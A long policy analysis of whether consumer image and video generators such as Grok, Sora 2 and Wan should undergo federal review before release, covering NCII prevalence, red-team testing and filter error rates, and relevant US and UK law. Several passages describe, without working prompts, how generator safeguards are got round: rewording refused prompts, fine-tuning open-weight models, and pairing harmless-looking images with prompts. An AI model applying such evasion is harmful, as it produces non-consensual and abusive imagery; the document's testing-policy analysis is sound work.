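CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not look at the prompts, so its total of three million is not the number of victims. It includes people who do not exist and presumably some users who wanted a picture of themselves. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled. Random error in a sample that large is under one percentage point, so nearly all the doubt is about the definition of a sexualized image and the AI tool that applied it.

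The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud, who examined the apparent minors by hand, found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing among 20,000, which would scale to about 7,000 across the same total number of images. Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge, so the two results may both be right, and both put the number in the thousands.

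Accounts of Oh's work conflict. Bloomberg Law reported about 6,700 images an hour, while Indicator, a publication on digital deception, gave that number for the full 24 hours. The hourly figure is much more likely, because the Times estimate works out at roughly 8,000 an hour. Indicator also cites the lowest published estimate, from the detection company Copyleaks, which saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it was watching.

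Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring consent. They collected about two million conversations and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. Only 57 of those came from users who wrote as though they were the person in the picture, so most of the rest were probably non-consensual. The sample contained about 41 confirmed cases a day, and the true total on X must have been higher.

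The later study used a much stricter definition and has no comparable data from before January, so the difference between 65% of images and 3% doesn't measure the effect of X's restrictions. The study does show that the abuse continued after X announced a fix. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so banning a few accounts might have helped considerably.

### How common the harms are

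The best survey figure for NCII made with AI comes from before the Grok episode. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, reports that 2.2% of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on investigating these offences, cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind, including threats to share real photographs. If the figures are comparable, about one victim in ten had been the subject of an AI fake. The share has probably risen since, though nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

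The CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, and the number of reports does not equal the number of children involved.

Many of the targets are private people. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found that about three-quarters of the requests for fake nudes they examined on the message board 4chan were for people who were not celebrities. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of the targets on X as private individuals, but the model that sorted targets by public role was right only about half the time. The studies agree more closely on the targets' sex, and in the X data 81% presented as women.

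Victims describe lasting harm. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who spoke of isolation and a break with their former social lives. That research covers real images as well as fakes, and the evidence for fakes specifically is thinner. A convincing fake still seems likely to do similar damage, since the people who see it may not know or care that it is fake.

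There are striking cases of impersonation fraud but no good totals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. It notes that victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime. In one study it cites, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Many of these scams need only a voice. Voice-only cloning tools are not consumer generators as defined here, so a rule for video and image products would miss a good part of the fraud that people cite in support of it.

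Election deception is the harm with the widest gap between fear and evidence. Public Citizen cited the NewsGuard test when it warned that Sora 2 threatened the 2026 midterms, but that test measured whether the model would make a fake, not whether anyone changed their vote. Laboratory studies find that AI-written text and conversation can shift opinions about as well as a non-expert human can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that they are effective outside the laboratory. It adds that some theoretical work and simulations suggest small effects, because spreading content costs money and persuasion is hard.

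To sway an election, a fake video has to reach undecided voters and survive the other side's denials. Most fakes will fail at one of those points, which is a reason to expect modest effects, though not a measurement of them. One well-timed fake in a very close local race might still matter, and researchers would have trouble proving it afterwards.

### Comparison with cyber and biological misuse

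A single misuse of a consumer generator usually hurts far fewer people than a serious cyber or biological attack could. In the Grok data, 86% of the confirmed conversations had one target. A fraud might cost a company millions, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in widely used software could reach thousands of organisations at once, including hospitals, and a pathogen can infect people the attacker never came near. The harm from even the worst documented deepfake is far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe.

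The order reverses when the harms are ranked by how often they happen. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, while biological attacks that kill large numbers of people are so rare that estimates of the risk rely mostly on judgement.

Comparing these harms requires a value judgment, even after multiplying severity by frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that an image tool leads to 100,000 intimate fakes of real people a year. The image tool is then worse if 1,000 such fakes do more harm than one death. People will disagree about that, and about whether to give extra weight to disasters that a society might not recover from.

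For the victim, a sexual fake is close to permanent. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct addresses even after X had removed the posts. The problem is easier to correct for the public, because a company can change its filters overnight and users will make fewer fakes the next day. After a cyber attack, an organisation can often restore its systems from backups but cannot make stolen data secret again. Updating a model would not stop a pandemic that it had helped to start.

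The people harmed also differ. A bank that fears hackers has a security team, insurance and access to regulators. A student whose classmate has made a fake nude of her has none of these, and she is usually not the developer's customer, so the company loses no business by ignoring her. Because the market will not protect her, there is a fairly strong argument for some kind of regulation, but this does not show that models should be tested before release.

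A consumer generator also causes harm more directly than most dangerous AI tools, because the output is most of the injury in an intimate fake. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, which gives the authorities more chances to intervene. Hacking tools fall somewhere in between, since AI agents can now carry out more of an attack themselves. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that someone creating and spreading an intimate fake used to need: find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and distribute it somewhere else. Grok on X reduced these to a single public reply.

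Defenders of the tools can answer that abusers had other options. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites 52 Telegram groups offering such services, with at least a million users in total in 2024. But ease of use seems to matter a lot. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The comparison with Grok is rough because videos take more work than still images. Still, many of the people who typed a request under a stranger's photograph would probably never have looked for a specialist site.

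### Can many private injuries make a public emergency?

Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, called what happened on X "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls". Public Citizen described Sora 2 as an "existential threat" to the shared information ecosystem. Neither made a full argument for federal review on this ground, but one could be constructed from their concerns and the data.

If the 2.2% figure applied to the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, about six million would have been the subject of an AI-made intimate image, each with an injury that the state could not undo. Governments do treat separate injuries as one emergency when there are enough of them, as the United States did in 2017 when it declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency.

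American law also already uses review before sale to address harm spread across many people. Regulators test a new medicine because millions of patients may take it, and a small risk to each adds up to many injuries. On this view, the lack of a single catastrophic event is not a reason to exempt image tools from review. The speed of the harm also supports review before release, since Grok made most of the images in the published estimates in about nine days, faster than any court or agency is likely to act.

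Supporters of a narrow federal programme can reply that threats to national security differ in kind. A successful attack on a payment network, or the release of an engineered virus, may do its worst damage before anyone has learned from it, whereas diffuse harm becomes visible while many more cases can still be prevented. The Grok episode only partly supports this argument. The outcry came within days, and X restricted the feature. But by then Grok had posted millions of images, X had chosen its own remedy, and the abuse continued.

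A better reply is that the programme's early access is meant to give banks and power companies time to fix their software, and people whose photographs are online have nothing equivalent to fix. Classified tests and the NSA's expertise would not help them much either.

Stretching the definition of national security is also dangerous. If many small injuries together count as a threat to it, so do phone theft and road accidents, and officials could use powers meant for rare emergencies on ordinary products. The export-control order against Anthropic in June shows how abruptly officials can use those powers.

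These replies are convincing as reasons to keep NCII out of a programme that national security agencies run. They are much less convincing as reasons to have no review at all, because they don't refute the comparison with medicines. Someone who wants image tools tested could accept everything in the last two paragraphs and still ask a consumer-safety agency to do the testing.

### A forged announcement during a crisis

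One kind of fake video might do harm on the scale that the federal programme is concerned with. It would appear during a standoff between two nuclear powers and show one president announcing a strike, or a general ordering troops to surrender. No source reports a disaster of this kind, so the argument rests on whether the parts of the scenario are plausible.

Making the video would not be hard. Researchers got Sora to produce footage of mass shootings and bomb scares despite its rules, according to a Guardian report cited in RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025). Checking whether the video is real might be harder. The Decoder reported that when NewsGuard showed Sora fakes to three chatbots, Google's Gemini failed to identify 78% of them, ChatGPT 92.5% and Grok 95%. People often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, though fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than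 those using sound or text alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A forged order is the less worrying case because armed forces send orders through channels that require authentication, not through social media. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to post a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. Even if the fake had been much better, Ukrainian units would have had other ways to find out whether the war was over.

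The public has no such channel, so a forged announcement could do more harm. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes before officials denied the story. A false evacuation order could get people killed in a crush. A rival government might react to a false report of an attack before anyone corrected it. Both would require bad luck as well as a good fake, because a credible denial usually comes within minutes. But the possible damage is large enough that some video harms could concern national security.

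The risk that a hostile intelligence service will fake a video of a president does not by itself justify federal review of consumer generators. Such a service can train its own model or download a strong open-weight one such as MiniMax H3. Tools that can fake a president are also widely available now, so holding back the next model for a month would remove little of the risk. Hacking is different because each new model may find software flaws that the last one could not.

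A reviewer worried about crises could check consumer products for something narrow, such as whether they will show a serving head of state declaring war. That check would miss a cloned voice on a private call to an official who has to decide quickly. Such a call may be more dangerous, because nobody else would hear it and be able to say it was false.

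## Whether review before release would catch the harm, and at what cost

A government tester with access to Grok's image editor before its launch in December 2025 could have found the problem in an afternoon by uploading photographs of consenting colleagues and asking the editor to show them in bikinis. Most other harms from consumer generators would be harder to find before release. Some come from features that a company adds later, and some from people who alter a model they have downloaded. Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children is also legally risky in the United States.

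### How testers examine a generator

Testers begin with a list of things the product should not make, such as sexual images of real people, gore or extremist propaganda. For each category, they write prompts or collect them from red-teamers. They add harmless prompts that look similar, because a filter that blocks every mention of blood would also block a film about surgeons. Then they run the prompts, and a person or another AI model grades the results.

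Commercial generators usually screen for harmful video at two points. A prompt filter checks the request and any uploaded picture before the model runs, and an output filter checks the finished clip. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, describes both. Sora 2's output filters scanned video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of each scene. They included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a separate AI model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content rules.

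Filters can err by letting harmful material through or by refusing harmless requests. A company can nearly always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a generator that refused every request would let no harmful material through. A figure for either error therefore means little without a figure for the other.

Researchers also measure the first error in different ways. *VMDT* (2025), an academic benchmark for video models, defines a bypass rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the system fails to refuse, and a harmful-content rate, the share of prompts that produce a harmful video. The harmful-content rate can be much lower if a weak model accepts unsafe prompts but produces videos too muddled to cause harm, though this protection disappears when the model improves.

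Grading can miss harmful content. *VMDT* took ten evenly spaced frames from each clip and used an AI model to judge them. Most clips lasted under ten seconds, so the model received roughly one frame per second. It could have missed a flash of nudity between frames, and frames alone would not reveal a cloned voice.

Much of the safety of commercial products comes from refusing requests. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, GPT-5 gave harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5, and most of those results were refusals. The open models in the same study showed no working safety filters.

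### OpenAI's results for Sora 2

OpenAI used outside testers as well as its own staff. Members of its Red Team Network tried to produce sexual content, extremism, self-harm, gore and political persuasion, and tested uploads and the use of people's likenesses. OpenAI gathered thousands of adversarial prompts from this work. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to do whatever the user asks, and checked how well the production filters sorted the resulting videos.

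The card gives the share of cases that the filters got right. Subtracting from 100% gives the error rates:

| Category | Harmful output missed | Harmless output blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.48% | 1.33% |
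| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The self-harm row shows the trade-off most clearly, with the fewest misses and the most false alarms.

These are good results, but a small miss rate can still let through many videos. Suppose, with invented traffic figures, that a service receives five million video requests a day and 1% of them seek sexual content using a real person's likeness. At a miss rate of 1.6%, 800 of those 50,000 attempts would succeed each day, or 292,000 in a year. If the filters also wrongly blocked 2.4% of the other 4.95 million requests, they would refuse almost 119,000 harmless requests a day.

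Both totals are rough, and the second is probably too high, because OpenAI's harmless test cases presumably resembled forbidden requests more than typical requests do. The first could also be too high, since the test covered only the output stage and a prompt filter would stop some requests earlier. But people who want a particular image try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, someone who made 43 attempts would have an even chance of getting the image. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent user learns which wording works.

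An error rate depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. In *ICAT* (2026), a test of whether video models can predict physical accidents, Sora 2 refused 42.0% of 12,538 requests, while Google's Veo 3.1 refused 2.1% of 7,428. By retrying and rewording the prompts that Sora refused, the outside researchers who ran the test still obtained 7,272 videos from each system. Their purpose was legitimate, so most of the refusals were probably false alarms from their point of view, at a rate far above the 3% that OpenAI measured for violence. The repeated attempts inflate the 42% figure, but not enough to explain the gap between it and OpenAI's result.

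Still, filters as good as Sora's prevent a lot of harm. The New York Times estimate implies that Grok made about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, out of roughly half a million images in total. The 800 in the example come from ten times as much traffic. The two figures count different things, but a reviewer could almost certainly have told the two products apart.

### What the tests covered and what went wrong

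Most of the problems people complained about after Sora 2's launch fell outside the categories in OpenAI's table. OpenAI published a score for sexual content that used someone's likeness, but none for impersonation, fraud, copyright or how well the watermark resisted removal. It also published no score for child sexual abuse material.

A filter's score can be accurate even if the filter lets harmful videos through, because the company's rules may allow them. The videos of dead celebrities may be an example. OpenAI said it would block text-to-video generation of public figures and of real people who had not consented, but the card does not mention the dead. If the company's rules allowed a video of Martin Luther King Jr., the filter made no error by letting it through. The fetish videos without nudity raise the same problem, because the women had opted in and the clips may not have broken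 any rule the filter was applying.

OpenAI's filters caught more than 95% of the political persuasion that broke its rules, yet NewsGuard got convincing videos for 16 of 20 false claims. Both results can be right, because a false news report need not count as forbidden persuasion, and *Sora 2 System Card* states that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content because it depends on context. For example, whether a clip of a politician resigning is satire or fraud might depend on which account posts it.

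Government examiners could write their own list of harms instead of using the company's, but that would help only with harms they had thought of. Before September 2025, few examiners would have thought to include fetish videos of fully dressed people. Now they would, so review should work better on the second product of a given kind than on the first.

### Features that arrive after launch

Sora 2's upload restrictions provided much of the protection at launch, since a user who cannot upload a classmate's photograph has trouble making a fake of that classmate.

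OpenAI relaxed the rule on photographs less than six months later. It said in *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) that users could now animate pictures of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had agreed. It also said that these videos went through stricter filters, which were tighter still for anyone who looked young. But an attestation is only the user's word. A review in September 2025 would have examined a product without this feature, so its findings about likeness would have been out of date by the spring.

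Animating an uploaded picture also seems difficult to make safe. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tested five models that make video from an image and a text prompt, and reported an 80% failure rate for existing guardrails across seven categories of malicious request. One likely reason is that the image and the prompt can each look harmless alone, such as a holiday photograph and an instruction to take off a coat.

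Grok's editing tool was another addition to a chatbot already on sale. A single review before launch would not be enough to cover such changes. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, advises that teams may repeat their tests when a model, feature or integration changes materially. A government that wanted the same protection would need a rule for deciding which changes require another review.

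### Models that users can alter

The difficulty is greater for open-weight models, because other people make the changes and the developer may never hear of them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Max Kamachee, Stephen Casper and colleagues, December 2025), the fullest study so far, examined which models people were using to make sexual video.

They first searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for general-purpose video models released since 2024 with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. The models they found belonged to ten families. They then counted search results for each family in three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on CivitAI (a site for sharing altered models and their output), and on an archive of CivitAI material. They compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the rest.

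Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the results in the sexual Reddit forums and 16% in the general ones. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had a larger share in the sexual forums, at 46%. Among altered models on CivitAI and the archive, Wan's share was 62% for sexual content and 41% for general content. Among videos on CivitAI, Wan made up more than 90% of both categories, with 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the general ones.

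The researchers argue that developers foreseeably contribute to abuse when they train a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, add no lasting safeguards and then release the parameters. They also say that sites hosting models built for abuse make the problem worse.

The counts support this only in part. They are counts of search results, not videos, and they cover all sexual content, which the researchers use as a proxy for non-consensual images. The study also could not show directly that weaker safeguards led to more abuse, because developers disclose so little. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply. Alibaba had reported filtering its training data for inappropriate content, without saying how, but people still used Wan to make sexual videos.

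Their best evidence that safeguards matter comes from still images. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on web data that contained a good deal of pornography, then filtered adult content out of the data for version 2. Searches on CivitAI for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 images linked to version 1 and 128 linked to version 2. That ratio of about 1,400 to one overstates the effect of filtering, because people had largely abandoned version 2. Some left because it could not make nudity, and some complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles. CivitAI had 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 and 186 of version 2, and the study's ratios of sexual to other variants (0.49 and 0.20) imply that version 2 also had only about one-eightieth as many ordinary variants. A fairer measure is the sexual share of all variants, which those ratios imply was about 33% for version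 1 and 17% for version 2. This suggests that filtering cut the sexual share by about half.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* is fairly specific about which safeguards survive a download:

- A separate safety filter does not, since the user can simply switch it off.
- Filtering the training data helps more, because a user then has to teach the model the missing material. Enough fine-tuning will still do it.
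- "Unlearning", which means further training to suppress an ability, is mostly brittle. One experimental method for image models withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content.
- A staged release lets the developer watch how people misuse a hosted version before it gives out the parameters, though this burdens academics and small developers more than large companies.

The study also recommends tests in which the examiner fine-tunes the model as an abuser would. None of the ten developers reported doing this. Unlike OpenAI's test, such a test has to measure how much work it takes to make the model harmful. The examiner might find, for example, that someone with one rented chip and 200 pictures needs an hour, or a week.

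The researchers argue that protecting the next model could still help even though Wan is already out, because many of the people who make these images are teenagers, whom a modest obstacle may stop. They compare this to online piracy, where by one estimate removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The argument is reasonable for today's models and becomes stronger if later ones are much better, because abusers will then want to move on from Wan.

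Review before release is the last point at which anyone can insist on a change to open-weight models, but the federal programme exempts them.

### The law on testing for child abuse images

AI-generated sexual images of children are generally illegal in the United States, and a tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed a crime. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether models can produce these images. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its statute, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution.

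Testers therefore work indirectly. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to make both an image of a child and an image of a nude adult can combine the two. A tester can check for each ability separately without breaking the law. A developer can learn from this method that the danger exists, but not whether the filters would stop it. Removing one of the two concepts from the training data may not eliminate the danger either. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary results from an experiment that filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

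The alternative is to work through partners who are authorized to store and view the material, then wait for their feedback. An engineer at Thorn said this slows the work and that the group would do more testing if the law were clearer.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from prosecution. After the Grok episode, she called for immediate hearings on one, according to her Stanford HAI profile page (*Riana Pfefferkorn*). OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures for something similar. The main worry is that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw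 the promise.

Britain has gone further with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The section covers intimate fakes of adults and extreme pornography as well as images of children. It came into force on 29 June 2026, but a laboratory has no defence until ministers have made the regulations and authorised the laboratory.

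The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a scheme in which Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. Ministers can then attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees to cover the cost, and withdraw permission. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum acknowledges that developers currently cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

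The need is growing. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it gives implies that the charity identified only 13 in 2024.

American reviewers would need similar legal protection. A federal agency might find it easier than a start-up to get assurances from the Justice Department, which is one of the few practical advantages of having the government do the testing. Testing for sexual fakes of adults is less of a problem, because testers can use images of people who have agreed or who do not exist.

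### Staff and time

The current programme's examiners specialise in cyber attacks. Reviewing image tools would require people who understand harassment, fraud and child protection, and who can cope with viewing disturbing output. It would also require knowledge of many languages and cultures. *AssurAI* (2025) presents a set of Korean tests for generative AI, built on the view that risks depend partly on local culture. An American agency would have to account for such differences in every community that uses these products.

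The number of examiners federal review would need depends mainly on what counts as a release. No reliable count of generator launches seems to exist. Arena ranks 51 text-to-video models, but that count includes older models and leaves out image generators. The numbers in the table below are assumptions, including 30 days and six people for each review.

| What needs review | Releases a year | Reviews under way at once | Examiners |
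|---|---|---|---|
| New models from major developers | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Those, plus significant new features | 300 | 25 | 150 |
| Those, plus apps built on other companies' models | 3,000 | 247 | 1,480 |

The government could afford thirty examiners. Hiring nearly fifteen hundred would mean creating a sizable new agency and competing for staff with the companies under review. The cheapest version of review is also the least useful, because it leaves out the added features that caused much of the trouble.

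*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes adding capacity to the existing programme by bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The research centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and expense but considers both manageable. That is plausible for cyber testing, where these centres have experience, but their secure buildings would be of little use for checking whether an app will undress a person in a photograph.

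### Small developers and incumbents

A 30-day wait costs a large company some sales. A start-up with a year's money left would spend a twelfth of it waiting, unless it could release something else. In practice, the delay would be shorter if the government tested alongside the developer's own team, and longer if the product failed the review and had to rejoin the queue.

Large companies would also have the advantage of knowing the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed its framework. More than 25 organisations from left and right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The same secrecy would do more damage in the market for image tools, which has many more small companies,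 because they cannot design products to pass a test they have never seen.

Publishing the rules would remove that advantage, but large companies would still pay far less per user, because a set of filters costs about the same to build for ten thousand users as for ten million. Congress could exempt small developers, as it often does. But "nudify" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs, can be very small businesses, and an exemption based on size could cover them. Many of their operators would ignore a review requirement in any case, so most of the cost would fall on companies already trying to behave well.

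### Could outside laboratories do it quickly?

Supporters of review can reply that it need not take 30 days. No named party has made this case in detail for image tools, but Liu's proposal and the way academics already work provide the basis for it. Independent laboratories would run a standard set of prompts and report the two error rates.

A laboratory could probably run 5,000 test prompts through a video generator and grade the results in a week, even with people checking several hundred of the grades by hand. *AssurAI*'s researchers could make only ten videos a minute with Google's Veo 2, which stopped them from repeating their runs. At that speed, 5,000 prompts would take a little over eight hours and, at an assumed dollar per clip, cost $5,000. *ICAT*'s researchers sent Veo 3.1 more than 7,000 requests in sixteen days.

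In a week of testing, large failures would be easy to find and small ones hard. If 3,000 harmful prompts produce no harmful video, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. On the hypothetical service described earlier, that could still mean 50 sexual fakes a day. That would be far fewer than 800, and the improvement over Grok would be even larger.

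Laboratories would need better access than they have now. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief, reports that none of seven leading developers offered full protection to outside testers, and that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend people who report flaws. A review law could require companies to provide access. It could also require that the test categories and pass marks be published, while the prompts are kept secret and changed often. Small companies would then know what standard to meet, and no company could train its filters on the test prompts.

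A laboratory that can test a product in a week for a few thousand dollars can also repeat the test when the company adds photo uploads. The government could not easily do the same with a month-long examination.

A quick test cannot give the company a reason to act on the result. By November 2025 xAI had deliberately allowed Grok's video tool to make sexual content, so a bad score in December might not have changed its plans. Publishing the score might have put some pressure on the company. A rule that kept the feature off until it passed would have been more reliable, but it would also have given officials power over what an image generator may show.

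## Whether laws that act after release are enough

An opponent of federal review can accept that consumer generators do harm, and that testers could find some of it before release, but still argue that other laws deal with it at lower cost. Most of these laws apply to the person who makes or shares a fake, or to the website that hosts it, and usually not to the company that supplied the tool.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Person who makes or shares a fake | Platform that hosts it | Maker of the tool |
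|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | In force | Up to 2 years in prison for publishing it, or 3 if it shows a minor | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No specific duty |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate, no House vote | Damages of $150,000 or more | Liable if it knowingly discloses the fake | No specific duty |
| NO FAKES Act | Out of committee, stopped on the Senate floor | Damages of at least $5,000 per work | Must remove it after notice and block matching copies | Exempt unless the tool is mainly for unauthorised replicas |
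| Minnesota's nudification law | Temporarily blocked by an appeals court | Not the target | Not the target | $500,000 per violation |

### The Take It Down Act

The main federal law on NCII is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. If it shows a minor, they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence.

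The offence covers only publishing, so someone who uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it private has not committed it. The picture must also be "intimate", a term borrowed from a 2022 statute that requires, roughly, nudity or sexual conduct. Many of the Grok images that researchers counted showed people in bikinis or underwear, so they would fall outside the Act, as would the fetish videos without nudity that Sora users made. The offence had been law for seven months when Grok's image editing became popular, and it did not prevent the episode.

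The second half of the Act took effect on 19 May 2026. Platforms must now give people a way to report intimate images published without consent. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If it does not comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties, currently more than $50,000 per violation.

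Enforcement of the removal duty is at an early stage. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the week it began. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), which directs people to a complaint page if a platform doesn't respond within 48 hours. These steps are weak evidence of how platforms will behave when the agency asks a court for a large penalty.

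Forty-eight hours is fast for a legal remedy, but at the rate implied by the New York Times estimate for January, Grok would have made another 400,000 sexualised images of women while X dealt with a single request. The victim also has to find the image before the 48 hours can begin. A slightly different version generated the next day is not an identical copy, so the victim has to make a new request.

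The duty applies to a "covered platform", which mainly means a service that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". X clearly qualifies. An app like Sora's, with a public feed, probably would too, but a tool that only returns a file to its user probably would not. The definition also includes services that regularly make NCII available, which might cover a "nudify" site. Even then the duty would achieve little, because it covers images published on the platform and not pictures that the site sends privately to its customers.

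### Two bills that would let victims sue

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue someone who discloses real intimate images of them without consent. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress), which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would extend that right to fakes. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it would cover making a fake as well as sharing it. A victim could sue someone who knowingly made a fake and knew, or recklessly ignored, that the victim had not consented and was likely to be harmed. A victim could also sue someone who asked for a fake and received it.

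Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They could sue up to ten years after discovering the fake or turning 18, whichever came later, and a court could let them use a pseudonym.

The House has not voted on the bill. Semblen's tracker of members' positions, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, lists it as held at the desk, so no committee is considering it either. Paris Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before its December break.

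Hilton told reporters that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. At one hour each, identifying who made each one would take about 50 years of full-time work. According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to determine who made a fake, but the bill gives them no new way to find out.

The maker of the tool would probably escape liability. A victim could argue that the company "knowingly produced" the image, since its computers generated it, but the company would reply that the user made the request and no employee saw the result. The victim would have a better chance against an app that advertised undressing people than against a general video generator that tried to block such requests.

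The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress) is broader in one way, because it covers realistic replicas of anyone's voice or appearance, whether or not they are sexual. It would create a property right in a person's likeness and let that person, or sometimes their heirs, sue anyone who made an unauthorised replica available to the public. Martin Luther King Jr.'s relatives might have been able to sue the people who posted the Sora videos under it, though the bill makes exceptions for satire, commentary and news. It would probably not cover a scammer who used a cloned voice in a private phone call.

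The bill deals with anonymous users more directly. A victim could file a notice and a sworn declaration with a court clerk, who would order the online service to hand over whatever identifying information it had. Platforms would also have to block later uploads that matched the digital fingerprint of a replica they had removed.

Toolmakers, however, get an express exemption. A company would not be liable for other people's replicas merely because it supplied the tool, unless the tool:

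- is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- has only limited commercial use for anything else; or
- is marketed for that purpose.

Copyright law has used very similar wording since 1998 for devices that break digital locks. Unlike such a device, which may have no other use, a video generator has thousands of uses, so Google, ByteDance and xAI could all show that their general tools fall within the exemption. The maker of a nudify app could even try to claim the exemption by arguing that the app was designed to undress anybody rather than a "specifically identified" person, though a judge might well reject that.

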